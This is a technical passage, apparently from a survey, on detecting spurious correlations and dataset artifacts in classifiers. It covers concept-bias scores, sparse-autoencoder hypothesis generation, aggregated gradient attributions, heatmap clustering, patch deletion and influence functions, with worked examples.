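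Friedman and colleagues also edited examples to add a pattern without making its usual label correct. For example, they made the ball white in the pair "Two black dogs splash around on the beach" and "The dogs are playing with a ball." The correct label is neutral, but black/white usually goes with contradiction. On examples that BERT had originally classified correctly, edits of this kind made it predict contradiction in 71% of 281 cases. Adding an adjective such as "sad" to a contradiction made BERT predict neutral in 46% of 1,470 cases, and replacing a word like "man" with "person" made it predict entailment in 22% of 389. A case counts if any one of several edits succeeds, so these rates are higher than the rate for a single edit. Still, this is much better evidence of reliance than the split by label.

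The structure also affects the statistics. If the feature is only "man" in the premise and "human" in the hypothesis, it also matches the premise "A man is feeding ducks" paired with the hypothesis "A man is feeding a human," where the two words are not aligned. Features without the alignment occurred in more examples but predicted the label and BERT's errors less well.

### Concepts chosen in advance

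A grammar groups phrases by their place in a sentence, so it may not group "Thai steak" with "three different kinds of salsa," though both are about food. In *Explore Spurious Correlations at the Concept Level in Language Models*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2023) counted concepts such as food instead. They studied four sets of reviews (films on IMDB, businesses on Yelp, shoes on Amazon and the restaurant dataset CeBaB) and one set of yes/no questions. Human annotators had already labeled the concepts in CeBaB. For the other datasets, ChatGPT listed the concepts in each text, and the researchers picked frequent ones that shouldn't affect the correct label. ChatGPT then marked which texts contain each concept, twice, and the researchers kept the results that agreed.

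After that, counting works as it does for words. For 10 of the 12 concepts in the review datasets, more of the texts that mention the concept are positive than negative. To measure the effect on a model, Zhou and colleagues define $\Delta_i$ as its accuracy on texts with label $i$ that mention the concept, minus its accuracy on texts with label $i$ that don't. With two labels, 0 for negative and 1 for positive, the score is

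$$\mathrm{Bias@C}=\Delta_1-\Delta_0$$

If mentioning music raised accuracy by 5 percentage points on positive reviews and lowered it by 7 on negative ones, the score would be 12. The actual score for music in IMDB was 12.1, measured with DistilBERT, a small version of BERT.

Eight of the 12 concepts scored above 1, the cutoff Zhou and colleagues used to decide which ones to correct. Only music and the style of shoes (11.6) scored above 4. Two of the eight, shoe size and service on Yelp, have the wrong sign for a shortcut learned from the skew, because most texts that mention them are negative but the model leaned toward positive labels. That leaves six of the 12 concepts with both a score above 1 and the expected sign.

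Some of those six scores may have other causes. When Zhou and colleagues removed texts until each concept had balanced labels, the score for music fell to 7.7, but the score for style fell only to 9.8. Perhaps satisfied customers who mention style write reviews that are easy to classify. Models can learn shortcuts between concepts and labels when the skew is extreme. When every training text that mentioned a concept had that concept's majority label, the score moved in the expected direction for 11 of the 12 concepts, all except music.

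Zhou and colleagues also argue that these shortcuts involve more than a few words, because masking the ten words with the highest PMI for a concept lowered six of the eight scores without removing the bias. But the ten words they masked for shoe size include "9m," "8w" and "7-75." Uncorrected PMI favors rare words like these, and masking them leaves many mentions of size in place.

### Concepts that a language model proposes

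*Describing Differences between Text Distributions with Natural Language* (Zhong, Snell and colleagues, 2022) uses a language model to propose concepts, which Zhou and colleagues had to choose themselves. The system compares two groups of texts, such as the examples with each of two labels. GPT-3 reads five texts from each group and completes a sentence about how the second group differs. Repeating this with different samples gives 60 proposals. A second model, UnifiedQA, then judges whether each proposal fits the second group's text better in 400 random pairs, each with one text from each group. The system reports the five proposals that separate the groups best. Zhong and colleagues fine-tuned both models for these tasks on 302 example descriptions.

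On MNLI, the system generated the description "a negative statement" for contradictions, which matches the word counts. On SUBJ, it labeled the objective group as plot summaries and the subjective group as quotes from film reviews. Several research groups had been using that dataset to test subjectivity without realizing this. On a spam dataset, it found more hyperlinks in spam. Zhong and colleagues then gave a classifier trained on the dataset ten of their own work messages that contained links. It classified all ten as spam, but none as spam after they removed the links. Ten messages is a small sample, but removing the suspected feature is the right kind of test.

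They also measured how often the system fails, using 54 classification tasks with known descriptions. For the best version, at least one of the five reported descriptions was close to a human's in 41 tasks (76%). In seven more, the best description was only correlated with the right one, as "people need shelter" is with "there is an earthquake." In the remaining six, all five descriptions were unrelated to the right one. A smaller GPT-3 with no fine-tuning and no second model succeeded in four tasks (7%), and adding the second model raised this to 17 tasks.

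These rates are for recovering the intended difference between the groups. That difference makes artifacts harder to find. For example, the best description of positive film reviews is that they are positive, and an artifact has to score high enough to be listed alongside many rewordings of that description.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

A model that reads ten texts at a time also misses most of a large dataset. Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, find candidate features numerically from all the texts and use a language model only to describe them. Their method, HypotheSAEs, starts with an embedding of each text, a list of 1,536 numbers that an existing model computes to represent its meaning. A single number in an embedding rarely means anything to a person. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that re-expresses the embedding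 $e$ as a list $z$ in which nearly all the entries are zero, then rebuilds the embedding from it:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(\mathrm{TopK}(W_{enc}(e-b_{pre})+b_{enc})),\qquad \hat e=W_{dec}\,z+b_{dec}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ to make $\lVert e-\hat e\rVert^2$ small. TopK keeps the $k$ largest entries and ReLU sets any negative ones to zero. Because only a few entries, or units, can be active for each text, each unit often corresponds to a recognizable concept.

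Next, Movva and colleagues fit a regression that predicts the label from all the units, with a penalty that forces most of the weights to zero. They adjust the penalty until the desired number of units remain. For each remaining unit, GPT-4o reads ten texts that activate it strongly and ten that activate it weakly, and describes the difference. It does this three times, and they keep the description that best distinguishes 200 further texts.

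Movva and colleagues tested HypotheSAEs on three datasets: headlines labeled by which attracted more clicks, Yelp restaurant reviews labeled by star rating, and U.S. Congress speeches labeled by the speaker's party. It produced 20 descriptions for each dataset. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then marked which held-out texts fit each description, and a regression tested all 20 together with a corrected significance threshold. Of the 60 descriptions, 45 passed, compared with 20 to 24 for three other methods, including NLParam, a 2024 successor to Zhong and colleagues' system. The 15 that failed aren't necessarily false, because a description can also fail by duplicating another one. When the researchers asked for 100 descriptions of the speeches, only 33 passed.

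A feature can pass and still be a weak predictor. For the headlines, each passing description had an AUC between 0.51 and 0.58 on its own, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Together the features add more. For the speeches, adding the 33 descriptions to an earlier study's list of 300 partisan phrases raised the AUC from 0.61 to 0.74. Of the 33, 28 stayed significant after controlling for the phrases, so they capture something that phrase counts miss. One of them is criticism of oil companies, where the phrase list had only "oil companies."

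None of this is evidence of artifacts yet. Restaurant reviews that mention plans to return get higher ratings, for example, but a plan to return is a legitimate sign of a high rating. Movva and colleagues were studying how people write and respond, so they had no classifier that they could check for shortcuts.

*What's in My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) applied the approach to seven datasets that developers do train on. Each consists of pairs of responses to the same prompt, usually from language models, with a label for the preferred one, usually from a person. The SAE describes the difference between the two responses' embeddings using 32 units, four of which are active for a typical pair. On LMArena, a site where the public votes on responses, refusing a request lowered a response's predicted chance of winning by 31 percentage points, after controlling for length.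 Many of the refused requests were harmful. The researchers trained a model to predict these votes and tested it on a separate set of safety comparisons, where it was right 8.9% of the time (guessing would give 25%). The examples with the strongest refusal feature contributed to this failure. After the researchers reversed the votes on the top 1,000, a newly trained model scored 46.2%, with no clear change on other kinds of questions.

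Controlling for length is a simple way to keep a known feature from filling the list. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) generalizes this by selecting units that predict the label after accounting for any variables the researcher names. Researchers could use it to set aside artifacts they already know.

The list of features also depends on the SAE. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) notes that SAEs trained from different random starting points often learn different features, so a concept's absence from one list is weak evidence that the dataset lacks it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that SAEs are useful for listing concepts that nobody has specified, which a search for unknown artifacts requires. They accept that SAEs may be worse than other methods at acting on already specified concepts.

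### When the description doesn't match the feature

Groups of phrases need names, unlike the single words on a PMI list, and those names can be inaccurate. Friedman and colleagues named their groups by hand, and some of the names are loose. The "positive actors" include Philo Vance, a fictional detective, and the "added prepositional phrases" include the infinitives "to get" and "to buy." Readers can catch these errors because they can see the phrases. An SAE unit gives only a number for each text, so readers may not notice when a fluent description fits it poorly.

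Movva, Peng and colleagues work out how much a poor match matters. Let $Z=1$ when a unit is active and $\hat Z=1$ when a text fits its description. Let $S(Z)$ be the gap between the average label of texts with $Z=1$ and those with $Z=0$, where labels lie between 0 and 1, and define $S(\hat Z)$ the same way. Then

$$|S(\hat Z)-S(Z)|\le\frac{1-\min(\text{precision},\text{recall})}{\min(P(\hat Z=0),P(Z=0))}$$

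Here precision is the share of texts fitting the description that activate the unit, and recall is the share of texts activating the unit that fit the description. For rare features the denominator is close to 1. If a unit's gap is 0.16 and both shares are 0.95, the description's gap must be at least about 0.11. If either share is below 0.84 for that unit, the formula doesn't guarantee any gap. This standard is hard to meet on the headline data, where 14 of the 15 passing descriptions had gaps of 0.16 or less.

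HypotheSAEs uses an easier test than this to choose descriptions. It compares texts that activate the unit strongly with texts that activate it weakly, and leaves out those that don't activate it at all, so a description that also fits thousands of inactive texts could do well. The final test on held-out data uses only the description, so a description can pass because it predicts the label even if it misdescribes the unit. This matters if someone uses the unit to pick out examples to relabel or remove, but not if they only want to know what correlates with the label.

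*What's in My Human Feedback?* tests each unit's description by having a language model read 300 held-out pairs that activate the unit and judge which response fits the description better. The researchers keep the description if these judgments correlate significantly with the unit's values. With 300 pairs and a correction for 32 units, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough, although it accounts for only about 3% of the variation in the unit's values. The researchers warn that the descriptions are incomplete and recommend reading examples across the range of a unit's values.

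They also compared the features with the reasons annotators had written for their choices. According to a language-model judge, 60% of the reasons matched at least one of the pair's four active features, compared with 33% for four inactive features chosen at random. Three outside researchers reviewed 47 predictive features and rated all of them interpretable and 41 helpful, though a description can be easy to interpret and still be wrong.

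Most of these checks depend on a language model to decide whether a text fits a description, and the model makes mistakes. Zhong and colleagues found that UnifiedQA couldn't reliably tell whether a message contained a link, which a one-line program can do. ChatGPT agreed with human labels for "service" in CeBaB 90.4% of the time, compared with 92.9% agreement between human annotators. If the errors are spread evenly across the labels, they only weaken a correlation. But if a model is more likely to detect mentions of service in complaints than in praise, its errors will create a correlation between service and negative reviews, and an overall accuracy of 90% doesn't rule that out.

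Even an accurate description can suggest the wrong explanation. In one of the preference datasets, responses that emphasize sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. Movva, Milli and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly unrelated to what the user had asked. Without reading them, one could mistake the result for hostility to environmental concerns, although 75% of the annotators identified as center or left-leaning.

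## Adding up gradient attributions over many examples

Feature attribution starts with a trained classifier, unlike counts and concept lists, which come from the data. People usually display the attribution scores for an input's tokens as a heatmap, with stronger color for larger contributions to the prediction.

A heatmap describes a single prediction. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trained a network to recognize what type of answer a question calls for, such as a number, a date or a yes/no. For "did charles oakley play more minutes than robert parish?" their method marked "charles" as evidence for a yes/no answer. They call this an undesirable correlation, and it probably is, but this heatmap can't show whether "charles" has the same effect in other questions, or whether any first name would.

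*Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience* (Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova, 2023) raises the same problem for "not" in inference data. A high score for "not" in one contradiction doesn't show that the model ignores the context whenever "not" appears. Reading thousands of heatmaps would help, but it takes too long, and people overlook patterns they don't find intuitive.

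Averaging attribution scores over many examples can considerably change which tokens rank highest. In a course notebook, Potts (2022) trained a small network to label sentences from film reviews as negative, neutral or positive, then computed attributions for the neutral sentences that it labeled positive. In "No one goes unindicted here, which is probably for the best," the word "best" scored 0.43 and the comma 0.045. Averaged over all such errors, the comma ranked first with 0.045 and "best" ranked fifth with 0.016. The average includes sentences that don't contain the token, so a common token with low scores, such as the comma, can outrank a rarer word with high scores.

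### Gradient scores for a single input

Let $e_i$ be token $i$'s embedding (768 numbers in the standard-size BERT), $F$ the model's output for one label, such as the probability of "negative," and $g_i$ the gradient of $F$ with respect to $e_i$, which is a list of the same length. An attribution method has to turn these lists into one number per token. Gradient L2 takes the length of the gradient:

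$$\mathrm{GradL2}_i=\lVert g_i\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_d g_{id}^2}$$

This measure of sensitivity is never negative, so it can't distinguish a token that supports the label from one that counts against it. Gradient times input multiplies each number in the embedding by its gradient and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{GxI}_i=\sum_d e_{id}\,g_{id}$$

In a linear model, gradient times input is the coefficient times the feature's value, which is exactly what the feature contributes. Neural networks aren't linear, and Sundararajan and colleagues show how the scores can fail with a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so gradient times input is zero too, even though changing $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A classifier's probability flattens out similarly as it approaches 1, so the examples where a shortcut made the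 model most confident may add least to the total score.

Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline $x'$, which stands for a blank input, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x)=(x_j-x'_j)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha$$

Here $j$ runs over the individual numbers in the input, and a token's score is the sum over the numbers in its embedding. The scores add up to the change in the output, a property called completeness:

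$$\sum_j \mathrm{IG}_j(x)=F(x)-F(x')$$

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) explains that completeness gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.3 accounts for 0.3 units of the change in the output. Gradient L2 and gradient times input don't generally satisfy completeness.

Consider $F=x_1x_2+x_1$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. The variables could be two words that are absent at 0 and present at 1, where the second word has an effect only if the first is there too. $F$ rises from 0 to 2. Its gradients are $x_2+1$ and $x_1$, which equal 2 and 1 at the input, so gradient times input gives 2 and 1. These sum to 3, more than the whole change. For integrated gradients, both variables equal $\alpha$ along the path:

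$$\int_0^1(\alpha+1)\,d\alpha=1.5,\qquad \int_0^1\alpha\,d\alpha=0.5$$

These sum to 2. The product term contributes 1 to the output. Integrated gradients splits that 1 evenly between the two words, while gradient times input credits each word with the full 1.

A much bigger problem than double counting arises when either word is enough by itself. Suppose a review contains both "terrible" and "2/10," and $F=x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$, which is 1 if at least one of them is present. With both present, the gradients are zero, and deleting just one word doesn't change the output either.

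| Function | Method | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ | Sum | Change in $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1x_2+x_1$ | Gradient times input | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2+x_1$ | Deleting one word | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| $x_1x_2+x_1$ | Integrated gradients | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | Gradient times input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | Deleting one word | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| $x_1+x_2-x_1x_2$ | Integrated gradients | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

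Gradient L2 gives the same values as gradient times input here, because each word is a single number equal to 1.

Integrated gradients scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline in the first example were $(0,1)$ instead of $(0,0)$, the scores would be 2 and 0, because $x_2$ wouldn't change along the path. A black image is a natural baseline for pictures, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues set all the embeddings to zero. No real sentence has all-zero embeddings, but they argue that this baseline works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Potts replaced every word with the padding token for a RoBERTa model and kept the markers for the start and end of the text. Sundararajan and colleagues also recommend a baseline with an output near zero. A two-label classifier may well give a blank input a probability of 0.5 or 0.7, in which case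 the scores explain only the difference between that figure and the probability for the actual input.

In practice, a program approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at $m$ evenly spaced points. In the first example, the scores sum to $2+1/m$, or 2.05 with 20 points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, though a translation system needed 100 to 1,000. They advise checking the sum each time. With 50 points, IMDB's 25,000 training reviews require 1.25 million gradient calculations, compared with 25,000 for Gradient L2.

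### Turning the scores into a ranked vocabulary

To rank a vocabulary, a researcher picks a set of examples, scores every token in them, collects all the scores for each word, reduces them to one number per word and sorts the words. The ranking depends heavily on how the scores become one number. These invented figures are for 10,000 reviews that a classifier labeled negative, with one score per word per review:

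| Word | Reviews with the word | Mean score | Reviews where it is among the top five tokens | Mean after adding 20 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ludlow | 2 | 0.60 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 4/10 | 700 | 0.45 | 630 | 0.44 |
| the | 9,800 | 0.04 | 1,470 | 0.04 |

The mean ranks "Ludlow", a character's name that happens to occur in two harsh reviews, first. Counting appearances among the top five tokens puts "the" first because it occurs so often. Dividing that count by the number of reviews containing the word puts "Ludlow" first again, at 100%. The last column treats each word as if it had occurred 20 more times with a score of zero, much as Gururangan and colleagues added 100 to their counts, and this puts the typed-in rating first. Any such penalty on rare words also hides real artifacts that occur in only a few examples.

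Signed scores can cancel out when averaged. Suppose "not" raises the probability of "positive" by 0.4 in 500 reviews that contain "not bad" and lowers it by 0.4 in 500 that contain "not good." Its mean score is zero, so a ranking by mean score would miss it. Averaging the absolute values gives 0.4 but doesn't show the direction. If the researcher groups the reviews by predicted label first, the signed means are 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other. Grouping by the correct label works less well, because it mixes reviews where a shortcut misled the model with those where it didn't.

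Many models also split words into pieces, so "unwatchable" might enter the ranking as "un," "watch" and "able," and "4/10" as two numbers and a slash. Ranking whole words requires rejoining the pieces and combining their scores. Adding the scores favors words with many pieces, while averaging them dilutes the score of a single important piece.

Text length also affects the scores. Because of completeness, the integrated gradients of a probability can't sum to more than 1, so the average is at most 0.002 per token in a 500-token review and 0.1 in a 10-token one. Without normalization, words from short reviews rank too high. Ebert and colleagues therefore rescale the scores so that every example has the same overall size. A review where no token had much effect then counts as much as one where a single token determined the outcome. Potts's code for displaying heatmaps also subtracts the mean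 score, so a token that supported the label can get a negative score if it was below average.

Ranking words using only the errors, as Potts did with his neutral sentences, can miss a shortcut, because a shortcut mostly gives right answers on test data from the same source as the training data. Reviews containing "3/10" are nearly all negative, so few will be among the errors. A ranking from errors also needs a comparison with correctly labeled examples. The comma at the top of Potts's list explains the mistakes only if it scores lower in the sentences that the network labeled correctly.

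### Grouping similar heatmaps

A ranked vocabulary treats words separately, so it can't show which ones score highly in the same examples. Clustering the heatmaps keeps that information. The practice comes from research on images. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined a neural network and a classifier based on an older technique, Fisher vectors, using a set of 9,963 photographs. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps for some horse pictures were brightest in the lower left corner, over a tag naming the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Cutting out the tag greatly weakened the prediction of "horse," and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse."

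Lapuschkin and colleagues developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to avoid reading every heatmap. They compute the heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output back through the network and divides it among the inputs at each layer, so that the pixel scores add up to the output. Then they shrink the heatmaps to a common size and apply spectral clustering, which links similar heatmaps and separates groups with few links between them. They also calculate a series of numbers (eigenvalues) from the links, and a large jump in the series indicates how many well-separated groups there are. A person then looks at each group.

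SpRAy found four groups of heatmaps for the horse pictures. One group highlights a horse and rider, and another highlights hurdles and other riding equipment. The other two highlight the tag, one in portrait pictures and one in landscape pictures. These two are probably separate because the clustering compares heatmaps by location, and the tag's position differs between the two orientations.

SpRAy also revealed that the neural network was recognizing airplanes partly by the padding the researchers had added to make the pictures square. For airplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue. Changing it strongly affected the output. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already gone through heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing that the network used the padding.

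Choosing the number of groups is partly a matter of judgment, and *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) calls it a critical decision. Small groups are harder to find. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) used SpRAy to sort images by whether they contained an artifact, and reports that it struggled with complex features and with severe imbalance between the groups. Struggling with imbalance is a serious weakness because stronger artifacts leave fewer counterexamples.

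### Clustering heatmaps of text

Ebert and colleagues compare heatmaps by word instead of by position, because a film rating can appear anywhere in a review, unlike a photo credit that stays in the same corner of an image. For each text, they list the score of every token in BERT's vocabulary, taking the largest if a token occurs more than once, and set all but the top five scores to zero. They compute the scores with Gradient L2, which was the most faithful method for BERT in earlier tests with planted shortcuts.

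On IMDB, they took 2,500 test reviews that BERT had labeled negative and sorted them into five clusters. The top tokens in four of the clusters were mostly words such as "terrible" and "worst." In the remaining one they were "10," "4," "3," "/" and "2." To measure how well this cluster captured ratings, Ebert and colleagues wrote search patterns for phrases such as "3 out of 10," which matched 245 of the 2,500 reviews. They also clustered the reviews in other ways. This table shows the cluster with the highest share of ratings for each method:

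| Basis for clustering | Share of the cluster with a rating | Share of all rated reviews in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 | 98% | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 13% | 16% |
| PMI between words and predicted labels | 12% | 19% |
| Average word embedding | 16% | 13% |
| BERT's final summary of the text | 12% | 58% |

About 10% of the reviews have a rating, so grouping reviews at random would give clusters with about 10% rated reviews. Only Gradient L2 did much better than that. PMI fails because "3" and "10" occur in positive reviews as well as negative ones. The choice of five clusters affects the comparison. With 20, BERT's final summary also gave a cluster in which 94% of the reviews had a rating, though it held only 21% of all the rated reviews.

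Integrated gradients satisfies completeness and Gradient L2 doesn't, yet integrated gradients didn't group the ratings together. This is a reason to be wary of choosing a method for its mathematical properties.

Half of the reviews with ratings were outside the Gradient L2 cluster, and most of these had at most one digit among their top five tokens. Either BERT relied less on the rating in those reviews or Gradient L2 underestimated its influence. The heatmaps alone aren't enough to tell which. When a review is clearly hostile throughout, the rating may be redundant, and the calculation for "terrible" and "2/10" shows that the gradient can then be zero for a word that would have been enough by itself for the prediction.

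Ebert and colleagues also examined a set of Wikipedia comments, about 10% of them toxic. In one dense group of non-toxic comments, every comment began with "redirect talk:" followed by a title. These software-generated comments made up more than 1% of the test set, yet PMI didn't associate either word with the non-toxic label. They then clustered only the comments that mention "gay," a word known for triggering false alarms. Some non-toxic clusters also had "sexuality" or "LGBT" among their top tokens. BERT already handles the contexts in these clusters, so to reduce false alarms they suggest adding harmless comments that use "gay" in other contexts.

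They also ranked the tokens in the toxic training comments by their average score over all of these comments, dropped tokens that occur fewer than 20 times and kept the top ten. Inserting each of these words at random places in 10,000 non-toxic comments raised the predicted probability of toxicity by 41 percentage points on average. The ten words with the highest PMI raised it by 31 points, and a list of 13 identity terms such as "gay" and "muslim" raised it by 6. Masking the three sets of words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 34, 22 and 12 points respectively.

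The ranking identifies words that strongly affect BERT's predictions, but those words may not be shortcuts. All ten are swear words or insults, including "stupid" and "idiot," and inserting an insult into a polite comment may really make it toxic. Five of the ten are also on the PMI list, so attribution's advantage comes from the other five.

Heatmap similarity can also explain individual errors. For example, BERT labeled the harmless comment "fine with me . ck" as toxic. The training comments with the most similar heatmaps contained swear words broken up by punctuation, which left "ck" as a separate token. Ebert and colleagues found plausible explanations for 22 of 28 puzzling errors this way and for 20 using PMI, but they acknowledge that this difference may not be significant.

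All of these experiments used BERT to choose between two labels. Ebert and colleagues expect the approach to work with other models and with text generation if the attribution method is faithful to the model. But a generative model has no single output to attribute. For the translation system, Sundararajan and colleagues attributed every output token separately. That way, a 50-token answer to a 1,000-token prompt produces 50,000 scores, and someone has to decide which output tokens matter. If the model only has to write a label, one can attribute the probability of that word, but the instructions then appear in every input, so they could fill the top of a frequency count. Integrated gradients' failure on IMDB is a reason to test the attribution method again for each new kind of model.

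### Deleting image patches one at a time

In *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers*, Kang, Anzaku and colleagues (2026) search image datasets without using gradients. A vision transformer cuts a picture into square patches, 196 in this case, and processes each patch as a token. Kang and colleagues remove one token, run the model again and record how much its confidence in the correct class falls. Removing the token avoids a problem with painting the patch black, which can change a prediction because the black square itself looks like something.

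They then compare the scores with a box that a person has drawn around the object:

$$\text{M-TSI}=\frac{\text{highest score outside the box}}{\text{highest score inside the box}}$$

A value above 1 means that the most influential patch lies outside the box. Kang and colleagues computed this value for three models on 38,775 photographs from ImageNet, a standard dataset with 1,000 classes, and averaged it by class. Among correctly classified photographs, ping-pong balls, hockey pucks and space bars had the highest averages for all three models. In some high-scoring photographs, the influential patches covered a watermark.

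Small objects raise the score partly by chance. A puck may fill a single patch, and the highest of the 195 other scores will often exceed that patch's score even if all of them are noise. Object size also complicates Kang and colleagues' comparison of correct and incorrect predictions. For the model trained in the usual way, with labels, the average M-TSI was 0.64 on pictures that all three models classified correctly and 0.94 on pictures that at least one got wrong. But for objects that fill 121 to 160 patches, the order reverses, with averages of 0.51 and 0.39 respectively. The overall difference therefore comes from the smaller objects.

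Kang and colleagues also compared their scores with Grad-CAM, a common gradient-based heatmap for images. Masking the 20 patches with the highest deletion scores lowered the labeled-data model's confidence by 0.20, compared with 0.11 for the 20 patches with the highest Grad-CAM scores. This favors deletion, but the test closely resembles the procedure that produced the deletion scores. In a more independent comparison, they added noise either inside or outside the object and measured which had more effect. The result matched M-TSI on whether the outside mattered more in 63% to 77% of pictures, depending on the model. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their scores against known artifacts. Deletion also shares a weakness with plain gradients. If either of two watermark patches is enough to support the model's prediction, removing just one has no effect.

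### Relations between tokens

Attribution scores only the tokens in the input, so it can miss artifacts that are relations between tokens or that involve something missing, such as the absence of any negation. Sundararajan and colleagues note that their method, integrated gradients, doesn't address how features interact. A variation on the earlier example compares $F=x_1x_2$, which needs both words, with $F=(x_1+x_2)/2$, where each word contributes separately. For the input $(1,1)$ and baseline $(0,0)$, integrated gradients gives each word 0.5 under both functions, so the heatmaps are identical even though only the first function depends on the combination.

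If the combination always involves the same words, clustering can still reveal it. Ebert and colleagues tested this with pairs of code words that jointly determined the label, and one cluster contained exactly the 227 examples with a pair. Clustering BERT's final summaries worked equally well on this test. But they note that their lists ignore word order, position and length, and can't reveal when a model uses only the hypothesis in inference data.

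Word overlap is even harder to find this way, because the overlapping words differ from one example to the next. If a model relies on overlap, its heatmap for the earlier pair about the judge and the actor might highlight "judge," "actor" and "paid," while its heatmap for the next pair might highlight "doctor" and "lawyer." Over thousands of pairs, the scores are spread across the whole vocabulary, and no word stands out. Adding up the scores by whether each hypothesis word also occurs in the premise might well expose the shortcut, but a researcher would only think to do that if they already suspected overlap.

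## Tracing predictions back to training examples

A list of the training examples behind a prediction might reveal word overlap, which a ranking of words can miss. Suppose a classifier predicts entailment for the pair about the judge and the actor, and the hypothesis repeats the premise's words in nearly all the training pairs that contributed most to this prediction. Someone reading those pairs could notice the repetition even if they had not suspected it.

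The direct way to measure what a training example contributes is leave-one-out retraining, in which you delete the example, train the model again and compare the predictions. Doing this for each of 10,000 examples takes 10,000 training runs. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, showed how to estimate the results from a single trained model using influence functions, a technique from statistics.

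### Deriving the influence function

Let $L(z,\theta)$ be the loss on example $z$ for a model with parameters $\theta$, let $R(\theta)$ be the average loss over the $n$ training examples, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize $R$. Now give one example $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ and minimize again:

$$\hat\theta_\epsilon=\arg\min_\theta\{R(\theta)+\epsilon L(z,\theta)\}$$

Each example already has weight $1/n$ in the average, so setting $\epsilon=-1/n$ deletes $z$. At the new minimum the gradient is zero:

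$$\nabla R(\hat\theta_\epsilon)+\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta_\epsilon)=0$$

Write $\Delta=\hat\theta_\epsilon-\hat\theta$ for the change in the parameters. If $\epsilon$ is small, the parameters barely move, so each gradient is roughly its value at $\hat\theta$ plus its rate of change times $\Delta$. The gradient of $R$ at $\hat\theta$ is zero, which leaves

$$\epsilon\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)+\big[H+\epsilon\nabla^2L(z,\hat\theta)\big]\Delta\approx 0$$

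Here $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of $R$. It describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. Since $\epsilon$ and $\Delta$ are both small, Koh and Liang drop the term that multiplies them together:

$$\Delta\approx-\epsilon H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

By the chain rule, the loss on a test input changes by its own gradient times $\Delta$. With $\epsilon=-1/n$, the estimated effect of deleting $z$ is

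$$L(z_{test},\hat\theta_{-z})-L(z_{test},\hat\theta)\approx\frac1n\nabla L(z_{test},\hat\theta)^\top H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

If this is positive, deleting $z$ should raise the loss on the test input, so $z$ was helpful for that input. If it is negative, $z$ was harmful.

A model with one parameter is small enough to check by hand. The least-squares fit of $y=\theta x$ to the points (1,1), (1,1) and (2,0), with loss $\frac12(y-\theta x)^2$, is $\hat\theta=2/6=1/3$, and $H$ is the average of $x^2$, which is 2. At (1,1) the gradient is $-2/3$, so deleting one of these points should change $\theta$ by $\frac13\cdot\frac12\cdot(-\frac23)=-\frac19$. At (2,0) the gradient is $4/3$, so deleting that point should change $\theta$ by $+\frac29$. The last two columns show the effect on the loss for a test point at (1,1).

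| Deleted point | Estimated $\theta$ | True $\theta$ | Estimated change in test loss | True change in test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 0.222 | 0.200 | +0.074 | +0.098 |
| (2,0) | 0.556 | 1.000 | −0.148 | −0.222 |

The estimate of $\theta$ is good for (1,1) but poor for (2,0) because of the dropped term. Deleting (2,0) reduces the curvature, as the sum of $x^2$ falls from 6 to 2, but the formula still uses 6. A point's share of the original sum is its leverage, which is 1/6 for (1,1) and 2/3 for (2,0). In this model, the estimated change in $\theta$ is the true change multiplied by one minus the leverage.

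In a large dataset, most examples have almost no leverage. Exceptions include examples with rare features. If a name occurs in only two reviews, each may have high leverage over the weight a simple word-based classifier gives that name.

### Which examples get high scores

Koh and Liang also work out the formula for logistic regression, a classifier that adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability. With labels $y$ of $1$ and $-1$ and a list of features $x$ for each example, the estimated effect of deleting an example is

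$$\frac1n\,y_{test}\,y\,(1-p_{test})(1-p)\,x_{test}^\top H^{-1}x$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the example's correct label. An example with $p=0.99$ therefore counts a fiftieth as much as an otherwise identical one with $p=0.5$. Outliers and mislabeled examples, which the model fits badly, tend to get high scores.

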